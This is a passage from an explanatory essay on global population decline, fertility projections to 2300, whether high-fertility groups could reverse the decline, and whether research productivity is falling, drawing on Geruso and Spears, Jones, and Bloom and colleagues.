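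Japan, whose population has been shrinking since about 2010, offers some early evidence of how depopulation affects the environment. *Biodiversity change under human depopulation in Japan* (Uchida, Matanle and Li, 2025) examined wildlife and land use as the population fell. According to The Week's *Is population decline good for nature?* (2025), the study found no automatic gains in the number or variety of species. Wildlife was more stable only where the human population was also stable. Elsewhere, people abandoned the land, built on it or farmed it more intensively. *Changes in Japan's food consumption footprints under human depopulation* (Barrahmoune and Matanle, 2026) found that the environmental footprint of Japan's food didn't shrink between 2008 and 2022, because the footprint per person grew.

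These findings count against the idea that nature recovers on its own as soon as people leave. But Japan as a whole has lost only a few percent of its people, so the findings are weak evidence about a world that has lost three quarters of its population.

### What people do for one another

Spears and Geruso also argue that people benefit from one another's ideas and specialized work. In the model by Budolfson and colleagues, the larger population is over 10% more productive by 2200, a gain many times larger than the extra climate damage. But it is poorer for the next few decades, as in Weil's simulations.

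The larger population ends up richer in all 192 versions of the model they tried. But every version assumes that more people, or the larger economy they create, will produce more ideas, so the versions test the climate result better than they test this assumption. Population Matters similarly objects that the argument comes from a model and doesn't demonstrate that population size determines discovery. It also points out that Elon Musk gave $10 million to the research group Spears heads. The paper discloses its Musk Foundation funding, and anyone can check its timing argument with the formula above.

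Nater says that innovation comes from education, not population size, and that crowding brings traffic, pollution and competition for jobs. The point about education is a good one for the next several decades, because a shrinking world could still gain researchers by teaching more of its people. Population Matters cites a UNESCO figure of 251 million children and young people out of school. In Jones's model, however, educating more people would raise the ceiling on income without removing it, just as moving more people into research would.

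### People who are never born

Some people would regret a smaller world even if everyone in it lived well. Spears and Geruso think it is better "if more good lives get to be lived, rather than fewer". Nater answers that many of the extra lives might not be good, given how many people are still born into poverty. That concern is fair, but the total view already accounts for it by subtracting the bad lives from the good ones.

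People who hold a person-affecting view reject the sum itself. If a couple decides against a third child, no child has missed out, and the same seems true of a billion couples. Many people find this obvious, but the view faces what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. A large change in policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations entirely different people are born. Suppose our choices leave the people of 2300 with a ruined environment. If their lives are still worth living, our choices have not made them worse off, because they wouldn't otherwise have existed.

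A strict person-affecting view removes most of the reason to protect the environment for distant generations, along with the reason to regret lives that never happen. Keeping the first reason without the second requires a view on which it matters how well future people live, whoever they are, but not how many there are. Judging a population by its average wellbeing does this, but oddly implies that adding a happy person makes things worse if everyone else is slightly happier. The total view has a notorious problem too, because it ranks an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

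In Kritik Bakis' *The Depopulation Panic* (2025), a reprinted review, the demographer Jennifer Sciubba objects that the moral argument for more people is a weak guide to action. Even if the world would be better with more children, that doesn't give any particular couple a reason to have one. Sciubba also fears that governments could use the argument to restrict contraception. Spears and Geruso insist that having children must remain a free choice, and they want societies to make parenthood easier.

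### Where the decline would stop

This view is weakest on what happens after the population has shrunk. If there were two billion people in 2400 and the fertility rate stayed at 1.66, the population would keep halving about once a century. Spears and Geruso stress that decline "will not spontaneously halt at some smaller, stable size". They want the population to stabilize eventually but don't name an ideal size, and Nater calls stabilization "a goal we can agree on".

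Nater thinks decline could stop because most people in surveys say they want two children, and money and worry about the future hold them back. Bryce Hach, who chairs Population Connection's board, also wants parenting to be easier. But if 15% of women have no children and the rest have exactly two, the total fertility rate is only 1.7, which is below replacement. Sciubba suggests that the drive for constant growth may itself put people off having children. If so, the shorter working hours that Mill and the post-growth economists want might raise the birth rate, but it is uncertain whether anything would keep it at replacement for centuries.

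A stable society would also have to survive rare disasters for thousands of years, which its defenders discuss much less. People in Mill's stationary state could still develop better vaccines or ways to deflect asteroids, though a smaller population would find the fixed costs harder to bear. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a post-growth society would create fewer dangers because it would use fewer resources and have no corporate race to build AI. They don't estimate how long such a society would last.

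H.F., a poster on the EA Forum, defended standing still, asking why humanity couldn't accept its present condition for more than 10,000 years and never build AGI. By January 2024, H.F. no longer believed that a permanent halt to technology was realistic.

Someone with a strict person-affecting view could answer that a civilization doesn't have to last forever. A disaster in 5,000 years would be terrible for the people it killed, but not for the descendants they would never have. If humanity instead died out because people chose to have few children, nobody would die early, and the main victims would be the last generation, who would grow old with no one younger to look after them.

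## Whether birth rates will stay below replacement for centuries

The Empty Planet result requires a population that keeps shrinking. Fertility is already below replacement in most of the largest countries, so the world's population will very probably start to fall this century. How long the decline would last is much less certain.

### Birth rates in 2026

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the world's total fertility rate in 2026 at about 2.2 or lower, according to a Chinese news report on their paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). The global replacement rate is somewhat above 2.1, so 2.2 is very close to it. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists other estimates of 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. Nobody can be more exact, because civil registration records only about 77% of births.

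The United States has better records. *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026) gives the number of births per 1,000 women in each five-year age group. The rates for 2025 add up to 314.8. A woman spends five years in each group, so demographers calculate that 1,000 women who had children at these rates throughout their lives would have 1,574, a total fertility rate of 1.57 children per woman. The same calculation for 2024 gives 1.60.

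The figure of 1.57 children per woman, however, assumes that women have children at 2025 rates throughout their lives. Birth rates fell among American women in their twenties and rose among those in their early thirties. The younger women will average more than 1.57 children if they are only delaying births, but not if they never have the children they put off.

Births are rising quickly in South Korea, long the standard example of extremely low fertility. The fertility rate rose from 0.75 children per woman to 0.80 in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). It reached 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026, and births over the first nine months of the year rose 14.3%, the fastest growth since records began in 1981 (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). But at 0.90, each generation is still less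 than half the size of the one before. In September, deaths outnumbered births by 4,705 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September*, 2026).

China and India are also below replacement, as are Bangladesh, Mexico and Vietnam, according to a US Census Bureau report described in Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026). China is much further below, at about one and a quarter children per woman in 2023, according to Geruso and Spears. The UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

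According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the recent fall in fertility has been mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, who used to keep the world average up. This surprised Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick most. They separated each country's own trend from the movement all countries share. Of 236 countries, 219 had a downward trend of their own, and none of these trends was leveling off. The researchers conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because children come in whole numbers, small changes matter. If five women out of ten each have one child fewer, fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3.

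### How a cohort projection works

Demographers project a population by following each *cohort*, the people born in the same year or few years, through its life. They start with the number of people of each age and sex. Then they apply death rates to find how many survive to the next age, apply birth rates to the women of childbearing age to find the number of newborns, and add or subtract migrants. They repeat this for each year or five-year period.

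A crude version with three age groups shows how it works. Suppose that everyone lives to 90 and has children at 30, and that fertility is 1.66, which makes each generation about four fifths the size of its parents'. The country starts out young, with numbers in millions:

| Years from now | Under 30 | 30–59 | 60–89 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 85 |
| 30 | 32 | 40 | 30 | 102 |
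| 60 | 26 | 32 | 40 | 98 |
| 90 | 20 | 26 | 32 | 78 |

The population grows by a fifth before it shrinks, a delay demographers call *population momentum*. Because of it, India's population should keep growing until the mid-2060s, as Down To Earth's *World population day* explains.

Momentum also makes projections over a few decades quite accurate. Geruso and Spears note that the UN's 1968 projection for 2000 was off by 4.6%, and its 1990 projection for 2025 looked likely to be off by 3.6%. Most of the women who had children over those decades were already alive when the UN made its projections. That isn't true of a projection for 2100, since a woman who has a child that year will probably be born around 2070.

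### Three projections to 2100

Most of the population projections that people cite come from the UN, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) compares the fertility rates these institutions assume. All three expect global fertility to be well below replacement by 2100.

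| Projection | Children per woman in 2100 | Peak population | Peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN (2024) | 1.8 | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s |
| IIASA | 1.7 | somewhat above 9.9 billion | 2070s in an earlier edition |
| IHME | 1.59 | about 9.7 billion in an earlier edition | 2060s in an earlier edition |

The UN's peak figure comes from IISD, a sustainable development think tank. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a lower and much earlier peak than any of these, at 9.0 billion in 2056.

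The UN has lowered its population projections. The 2019 edition of its *World Population Prospects* projected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing, according to the data site Voronoi. The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086. *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

The gap between 1.8 and 1.59 children per woman makes little difference by 2100, but a large one if those rates continue afterward. After ten more generations, births would fall to about 27% of their starting level at 1.8, and to about 8% at 1.59.

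The institutions disagree mainly about what happens after fertility has become very low. IIASA asks panels of experts, while IHME links fertility to education, contraception, child mortality and population density. In the UN's model, very low fertility rises back toward a long-term level estimated partly from countries where fertility has already recovered. The first version of this part of the model used data from 21 countries, 19 of them in Europe. The UN accordingly assumes that fertility in countries whose populations have already peaked will recover to an average of 1.4 children per woman by 2100, which is still far below replacement.

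Ciganda and colleagues tried to avoid such assumptions by training a small neural network on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories. In tests on past periods, it was about as accurate over 15 years as the UN's model overall, and more accurate for countries that started below 1.5 children per woman. Fertility in the historical record tended to rise slightly from levels below about 1.5 and to fall from higher ones.

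For 2038, the network projects that 58 of 130 countries will have fertility below 1.5 children per woman, compared with 42 in the UN's projection and 44 in 2023. But it projects only 12 below 1.3, half as many as IHME. Very low fertility would therefore spread to more countries without falling much further. South Korea's rebound fits this pattern, although the network did not predict the country's earlier fall below one child per woman. Where fertility was still at or above replacement, the network's forecasts were on average about 0.1 children too low. Those countries will produce much of the remaining population growth, so this error is a reason to be a little skeptical of the forecasts in which population peaks earliest.

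### Projecting to 2300 and beyond

Spears and colleagues extended the UN's population projection past 2100, assuming that every country then settled at a fertility rate that is already common. At 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion have been born so far, so about four fifths of all human births would already have happened. Annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350.

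| Long-run fertility | Where it was normal in 2023 | Share of all human births still to come | Births fall below 20 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% | 2495 |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% | 2345 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 15% | 2275 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% | 2240 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 14% | 2235 |

Geruso and Spears conclude that the exact fertility rate makes little difference in the long run, which is true within the range of the table but not close to replacement. Once fertility settles below replacement, each generation is *r* times the size of the last, where *r* is the fertility rate divided by the replacement rate. All births from then on add up to 1/(1 − *r*) times the births of the first generation. With replacement at 2.05, the figure Geruso and Spears use, that multiple is about 5 at a fertility rate of 1.66, 8 at 1.8 and 20 at 1.95. At 2.05 the total has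 no limit. An extra 0.15 children per woman therefore raises the total far more at 1.8 than at 1.2.

These scenarios show what happens if fertility settles at a certain rate and stays there for centuries. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it gives no reason to think fertility will stay there. Geruso and Spears say that 1.66 is not a prediction, and that nobody should expect the calculation to hold until the last couple has one child.

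The statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková found a 90% chance that world fertility stays below replacement out to 2300, according to Geruso and Spears, with a median of 1.72 children per woman in both 2250 and 2300. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, his review of *After the Spike*, the political scientist David Karpf says the book puts far too much confidence in this number, because he knows of no hundred-year prediction by an economist that held up.

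The objection is strong. The year 2300 is 275 years after 2025, but the worldwide records used for such models go back only to 1950. The 90% is best read as the chance of continued decline if fertility keeps behaving roughly as it has since 1950. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something unprecedented in these records changes people's decisions about having children, and that the chance of decline is then 50%. The overall chance of decline would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. That is still high, but it leaves a 22% chance, rather than 10%, that the decline does not continue.

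### Whether any country has come back

Geruso and Spears also offer evidence that doesn't depend on a model. They looked at *completed cohort fertility*, the average number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years. Postponed births can't distort this measure. Among cohorts born since 1950, it has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records, and it has not risen above 2 again in any of them. It is now 1.8 in Canada, 1.5 in Taiwan and 1.4 in Japan.

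None of the 27 countries has recovered, which is striking, but each has had only a few decades to do so, since only women born by about 1980 have finished having children. The countries are also far from independent cases, because they share much of the same economy, technology and culture.

Ciganda and colleagues looked at more countries, using yearly rates. By 2006, fertility had fallen below 1.5 in 55 countries and territories. In 40 of them, it later rose by at least 0.2, so recoveries are common. But 32 of the 40 have since fallen back below 1.5, and more than half of the 55 are now at or below their earlier low.

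Kazakhstan is the best counterexample. Its fertility fell to about 1.8 in the hard years after the Soviet breakup, then rose above 3 by 2021. So a country can rise back above replacement and stay there for years. But 1.8 is not very low, and Kazakhstan had been well above replacement only a decade earlier. No country has yet gone from below 1.5 to a lasting rate above replacement.

### What birth policy has achieved

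Governments have tried to raise birth rates with both force and money. Romania probably made the harshest attempt. Its communist government banned most abortions in 1966, and births nearly doubled the next year. Fertility then fell for most of the next fifteen years as people found ways around the ban, and many women died from illegal abortions.

China tried to force births down, and even that had less effect than people often suppose. The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, points out that China's birth rate had already plunged before the one-child policy began in 1980. It then rose and didn't fall back to its 1980 level until 1993. Part of that rise must have come from the large generation of the 1960s reaching childbearing age, so the policy may still have prevented many births. When China dropped the policy in 2015, births rose for two years and then fell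 steeply. Sumner also cites the demographer Wang Feng, who thinks administrative power is much better at stopping couples from having children than at persuading them to have more.

Financial support for parents has a weak record too. Singapore has encouraged larger families for decades, yet its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the ten years to 2025, according to the Russian news agency АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026). The prime minister then announced more support. Geruso and Spears say that no pro-parent policy has ever brought fertility back to a level that would stabilize the population, and that nobody really knows why birth rates are falling almost everywhere.

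Births are rising in South Korea, which has subsidized parents for about two decades, but its statistics ministry attributes the rise to more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes toward having children. Having more people in their thirties increases the number of births but doesn't by itself raise the fertility rate, so marriages and attitudes are left to explain the increase in that rate. Subsidies may have contributed to both, but the figures don't isolate their effect. One policy clearly changed the timing of marriages, which fell by 11.7% in September partly because couples were waiting for a payment to newlyweds that starts next year.

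Karpf thinks many small measures, such as parental leave, preschool and cheaper housing, could raise birth rates enough over a very long time without any dramatic policy, and he considers them worth having anyway. To get from 1.57 births per woman to replacement, about half of American women would have to have one more child each. That is a big change, but governments would have generations to bring it about.

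### Whether high-fertility groups would take over

Population decline might also end without most people changing their minds about how many children to have, if cultures with high birth rates eventually make up most of the population, as Lifland suggested. The economist Robin Hanson expects the world's decline to end this way, and names insular religious groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews as candidates.

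Suppose such a group makes up 1% of the population. Its women have four children each and none of the children leave, while everyone else has 1.5. In each generation the group grows relative to the rest by a factor of 4/1.5, or about 2.7. It equals the rest after *n* generations, where

(1/99) × (4/1.5)<sup>*n*</sup> = 1, so *n* = ln 99 / ln(4/1.5) ≈ 4.7.

At thirty years per generation, that takes about 140 years. Total births fall for nearly four generations, to about 43% of their starting level, and return to the starting level about two centuries after the decline began. In this scenario, the population never falls anywhere near ten million.

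The result depends heavily on how many children stay. If those who leave have 1.5 children like everyone else, the same calculation gives:

| Share of children who stay | Generations until the group is half the population |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.7 |
| 90% | 5.5 |
| 80% | 6.9 |
| 70% | 11.5 |
| less than about 69% | never |

To end the population decline, the group has to keep just over half its children, but it never has to become a majority. If fewer than about 51% stay, the group shrinks, because 51% of four children is about 2.05, the replacement rate. If 51% to 69% stay, it keeps growing but remains a minority, because so many of its children join the wider society. Those who leave replenish that society, so the total population eventually grows again.

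The Amish seem to keep far more than half of their children in the community. A commenter on Hanson's blog puts the share above 90% and says it has been rising, perhaps because the families least suited to Amish life have already left. The Amish population grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today, doubling roughly every twenty years despite the people who left.

Geruso and Spears don't expect high-fertility groups to prevent population decline. They argue that these groups are also having fewer children than they used to. High fertility once meant six children per woman, now often means 2.5, and may soon mean 1.8. Using survey data from India, they divided the country into sixteen groups by education, region and religion, and found fertility falling in all of them. Even among Israel's ultra-Orthodox, fertility has fallen from about 7.5 children per woman in the early 2000s to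 about 6.5.

If the group in the example averaged 2.5 children per woman instead of four, it would have to keep 82% of them to maintain its size. If none of them left, it would need nine generations to catch up with the rest of the population. At 1.8 children per woman, it would shrink as the rest of the population does.

Geruso and Spears also cite evidence that family size is only weakly passed from parents to children. In populations with fertility below three, differences between groups raise the overall rate by only about 4%, which would lift a rate of 1.66 to 1.73. But this figure is weak evidence about the Amish in 2300, because it describes ordinary populations today. A very small sect with very high fertility barely affects such an average, even though it may later become large.

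The bigger obstacle is that these groups are small. The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox together number about two and a half million, or 0.03% of humanity. At the rates in the first example, a group that small would need more than eight generations, about 250 years, to match the rest of the world in population. Geruso and Spears cite a simulation in which a small high-fertility group took about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. They also ask how a community that depends on close social control would keep its customs once it had hundreds of millions of members.

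Amish children usually leave school at about 14, and many ultra-Orthodox boys study little science or mathematics. If groups like these became most of humanity, the population of a tool-only civilization could recover while the number of researchers kept falling. The people who left these groups would matter most for research, but there would be few of them if the groups kept nearly all their children.

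### What later generations may want

Karpf's main objection is that people who live through a long decline may want more children than people do now. He imagines the year 2175, when the population has fallen from ten billion to about four billion and there are far more buildings than people need. He thinks it at least plausible that people would respond to the extra space by having slightly larger families. He adds that, unlike carbon in the atmosphere, a low birth rate today doesn't prevent people from choosing a higher one later.

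Tastes change, and lately they have shifted toward wanting fewer children. NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta study that found American women in their late teens and twenties are much less likely to want children than earlier generations were. Cheap housing hasn't raised birth rates much so far. Rural Japan has millions of empty homes and a fertility rate far below replacement. Geruso and Spears mention a possible "low fertility trap", in which economies and customs adapt to small families, making large ones harder to have.

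Sumner thinks AI makes long-range fertility forecasts almost impossible. If robots did nearly all the work, people might enjoy their free time too much to have children, or they might come to find their meaning in family life. He expects such a change even without superintelligence, so it could also happen in a tool-only civilization that allows very capable machines.

The population could recover even if people decided late to have more children, but the recovery would be slow. If the population had fallen to one billion and fertility then rose to three children per woman, it would take about 165 years to return to eight billion. At 2.5 children per woman, it would take more than three centuries.

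## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

The height of Jones's ceiling depends partly on β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Jones took his value of about 3 from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which calculates how much progress a given amount of research has produced in different fields over time, in some cases as far back as the 1930s. In almost every field, the same amount of research now produces much less progress.

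### How Bloom and colleagues measured it

Research productivity is the rate of technological growth divided by the research effort that produces it. To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of highly educated workers. If a firm spends $10 million on R&D and these workers earn $100,000 on average, the firm has 100 "effective researchers". The method also converts spending on laboratory equipment into the number of these workers the same money would have hired.

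They measure progress in the whole economy by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra workers and machines can't explain. For single technologies, they use physical measures such as crop yields. Single technologies matter because growth per researcher could fall in the whole economy just because researchers had spread out over more products, even if each product was improving as easily as ever. Spreading out can't explain a fall in growth per researcher for a single product.

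Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year. That pace stayed roughly constant between 1971 and 2014, but the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold. If the research effort in 1971 counts as one unit, each unit produced 35 percentage points of growth in 1971 and about 2 (35/18) in 2014. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell 6.8% a year, a rate that halves it about every ten years.

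| Measure of progress | Yearly change in research productivity | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs approved | −3.5% | not estimated |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | −3.7% | not estimated |
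| Years of life saved, breast cancer | −6.1% | not estimated |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | −0.6% | not estimated |
| US total factor productivity | −5.1% | 3.1 |

Bloom and colleagues give two figures for each crop because they count research effort in two ways. The narrow count covers research on better seeds, which rose 23-fold for corn between 1969 and 2009. The broad count adds research on protecting crops from weeds and pests, and rose only about fivefold. Only cotton escapes the general decline in research productivity, and only on the broad count.

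For drugs, the measure of output is the number of new molecules that US regulators approve each year. Approvals nearly doubled between 1970 and 2015 while research effort rose ninefold, so each researcher's output fell by a factor of about five. The rows on disease divide the years of life gained from better survival by the number of scientific publications on the disease. Counting only publications on clinical trials makes the declines steeper, at 5.7% a year for all cancers.

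Across the whole US economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by almost half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. At that pace, the US has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

### From the cases to β

When λ is 1, Jones's idea production function makes growth per researcher equal to α*A*<sup>−β</sup>. Each time the stock of ideas *A* grows by 1%, growth per researcher falls by about β%. So

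β = (yearly fall in research productivity) / (yearly growth in *A*).

Dividing the annual decline in research productivity by the annual growth rate gives 6.8/35, or about 0.2, for chips. For the whole economy, where productivity grew by an average of about 1.65% a year, the ratio is 5.1/1.65, or about 3.1. Research productivity fell faster in chips, but chips also improved much faster, so each doubling made the next one only slightly harder.

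A β of about 3 is the estimate for the whole economy, although Jones describes it as the finding across a range of cases. The estimate for chips is far lower, and the estimates for most crops are higher. In the worked example, income would reach at most 2.5 times today's level if β were 0.2, and 1.4 times if β were 5.

If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, some of the fall in research productivity comes from that duplication rather than from ideas getting harder to find. With λ = ¾, the whole-economy figures give a β of about 2.4, close to the 2 that Jones uses.

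### Whether the statistics capture new technology

Productivity statistics may miss much of the value of new technology. Search engines are free to use, so most of their value isn't included in measured output. Statisticians also struggle to judge how much better this year's phone is than last year's.

Even if the statistics understate growth, the error is too small for research productivity to have stayed constant. Research effort rose 23-fold, so growth would also have had to rise 23-fold, from about 2% a year in the 1930s to nearly 50% a year by the 2000s. Nobody thinks the statistics are missing that much, and the figures for chips and crops don't depend on prices.

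Mismeasurement could still change β. If measured growth had been one percentage point too low in every year since the 1930s, β would be about 1.8 instead of 3.1. Current growth would also be 2% instead of 1%, and the ceiling in the worked example would rise from 1.6 to 2.3 times today's income.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* instead questions the use of percentage growth per researcher as the benchmark. In absolute terms, chip research has become far more productive. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so each researcher in 2014 added roughly 160,000 times as many as a researcher in 1971. But the choice of benchmark matters less elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues already count drugs and years of life in absolute terms, and find that research productivity fell for both. For the whole economy, the absolute gain in productivity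 per researcher fell by a factor of about 12, compared with 41 for the percentage gain.

### Whether research spending measures effort

Part of the recorded 23-fold increase in research effort may not be real. In the 1930s, many inventors worked in small workshops whose spending nobody recorded as research. Companies today have tax incentives to label as much of their work as possible "research", and some of their recorded research spending goes toward meeting regulations or blocking competitors. If these factors account for half of the increase, β for the whole economy would be about 2.5.

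Research productivity has also declined when measured per researcher, though by less. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, notes that the number of US researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s. Income per person grew by about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999, and 1.4% since 2000. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of more than 3.5 between the first period and the last.

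Ritter also points out that Bloom and colleagues, despite their title, mostly show that research yields less growth, not why it does. Ideas might be getting harder to find, since earlier scientists may have made the easiest discoveries and each new generation has more to learn before it can contribute, which economists call the *burden of knowledge*. Another possibility is that the institutions that fund and organize science have become worse, which the White House science office seems to believe. The institutional explanation is more hopeful for a civilization that has to rely on human researchers, because a government can reform a funding agency but can't make discoveries easier.

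### Whether firms have become worse at using ideas

Research could also be yielding as many ideas as ever while the economy gets less out of them. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of R&D have been rising. Firms that increase their patenting also gain about as much productivity as they used to. But the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. This suggests that something other than a shortage of ideas is slowing firms' growth.

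Patents may have become less valuable. A company might now split one invention into five patents, or patent trivial improvements to keep rivals away. The steady link between patents and firms' productivity is fairly good evidence against this, although it can't show whether a firm gained from a patent at a competitor's expense. Patents are also a poor measure of basic science.

If Fort and colleagues are right, the true β is lower than 3, and adding researchers would do less for growth than Jones's model suggests. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, argues that large numbers of AI researchers may therefore not bring the rapid growth some people expect. The magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

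This would not necessarily be good news for a shrinking society. New firms are one of the main ways that ideas reach the market, and they have become rarer in the US. Jones cites several papers that attribute a substantial part of this decline to slower growth of the labor force. Population decline might therefore slow economic growth in two ways, by reducing the number of inventors and the number of businesses that try out their inventions.

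### Whether new fields bring easy discoveries back

Research on any one technology probably gets harder with time. Engineers improved vacuum tubes until there was little left to improve, then switched to transistors, which had more room for improvement. If new fields open often enough, science as a whole could keep its pace even if every field showed the decline that Bloom and colleagues found.

The whole-economy figures count against this, because they include computing, biotechnology and every other field that opened after 1930, and research productivity still fell 41-fold. Bloom and colleagues also studied individual firms, which can move from an old product to a new one. Research productivity fell at most of them, by around 10% a year on average, though it rose at some.

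New fields have slowed the decline, and a future one could be larger than any before it. But unusually many new fields opened in the past ninety years, and growth per researcher still fell.

### The dispute over disruptive science

Another line of evidence uses citations instead of economic statistics. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in the journal *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" since 1945. They used a measure called the CD index, which asks whether later work that cites a paper also cites the older work that the paper builds on. If it doesn't, the paper has presumably made the older work less relevant. For papers that appear within five years of the original,

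CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number that cite only the original paper, *B* the number that cite both the paper and something in its reference list, and *R* the number that cite only something in its reference list. With *F* = 6, *B* = 2 and *R* = 2, the index is 0.4. It runs from −1 (purely consolidating) to 1 (purely disruptive).

*Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) reports that the average disruption score across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010. In the social sciences, it fell from 0.52 to 0.04.

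*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports a flaw in the data. A paper with no recorded references has no *B* and no *R*, so its index is 1, the maximum, as soon as anyone cites it. In the data, 972,161 papers had this score, but a bug in plotting software hid them from the original charts. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers that their own database listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have them. The database misses references more often for older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. Without the papers that scored 1, the decline almost vanishes for papers and shrinks for patents.

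Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics' data were flawed. About 20% of the works they could check in the critics' database weren't research, and the database included 456 *For Dummies* guides, which cite nothing. Of the 100 papers the critics sampled, 48 are also in the database that the original study used for papers, which lists references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues also ran the critics' statistical model and still found that papers' disruptiveness scores fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

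That remaining decline is statistically solid, but it is only about a fifth of the original drop. The model also adjusts for other changes in how people cite, so bad records don't account for all of the difference. Both sides could be partly right, since most of the drop may come from bad records and changing citation habits while a smaller decline is real.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raise a separate problem. Scientists now publish and cite more, so a later paper is more likely to cite something in an earlier paper's reference list, which lowers the index even if the science is equally original. By The Economist's account, their reanalysis found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. A 2024 version of their paper also cites Macher and colleagues, who restored missing patent citations and found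 rising disruption in several areas of information technology. Park and colleagues reply that nearly 100 studies have found a decline, some of them without using citations. They add that disruptiveness has risen in young fields such as AI and fetal surgery, so the measure does not always fall.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply in August 2026. The critique's title now says only that data problems can "partially" drive the decline. VUB, the critics' university, goes further and says that almost all of the reported decline disappears, but adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, maintains that the decline is real and large. In October, Curry (2026) described the dispute in *Meta Morsels 3* as "not yet fully resolved", with signs of a possible compromise.

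Even if Park and colleagues are entirely right, a drop in average disruptiveness doesn't mean fewer breakthroughs. Their 2023 paper found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same while the total grew enormously. If many more researchers are producing a steady flow of breakthroughs, research productivity has fallen but breakthroughs haven't stopped. If the critics of Park and colleagues are right, the finding of Bloom and colleagues is unaffected, because it doesn't use citation patterns.

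### A slowdown is not a plateau

Growth can continue forever while research productivity falls, as in Jones's model with a constant population. The essay *Draft for comment* likewise argues that ideas can get harder to find without causing stagnation. Ideas have presumably been getting harder to find for most of history, yet growth sped up after 1800 because the number of people looking for them rose faster.

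A technological plateau would be a different situation, in which productivity in the most advanced economies stopped growing, or almost stopped, for several decades while they still did plenty of research. Physical measures such as crop yields, the cost of energy and survival from disease would also have to level off, since economic statistics might miss some progress. A halt caused by war or by closing the laboratories wouldn't count.

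Some individual technologies have reached a plateau. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, and processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, although transistor counts kept growing. Technology in general shows no sign of a plateau. US income per person, growing at 1.4% a year, still doubles every 50 years, compared with every 28 years at the postwar rate of 2.5%.

Research also still returns more than it costs. Ritter cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal nondefense R&D adds about $2 to $5 to GDP over three decades. This is consistent with falling research productivity because the economy has grown. A 1% improvement takes more researchers than it used to, but its value rises in proportion to the size of the economy.

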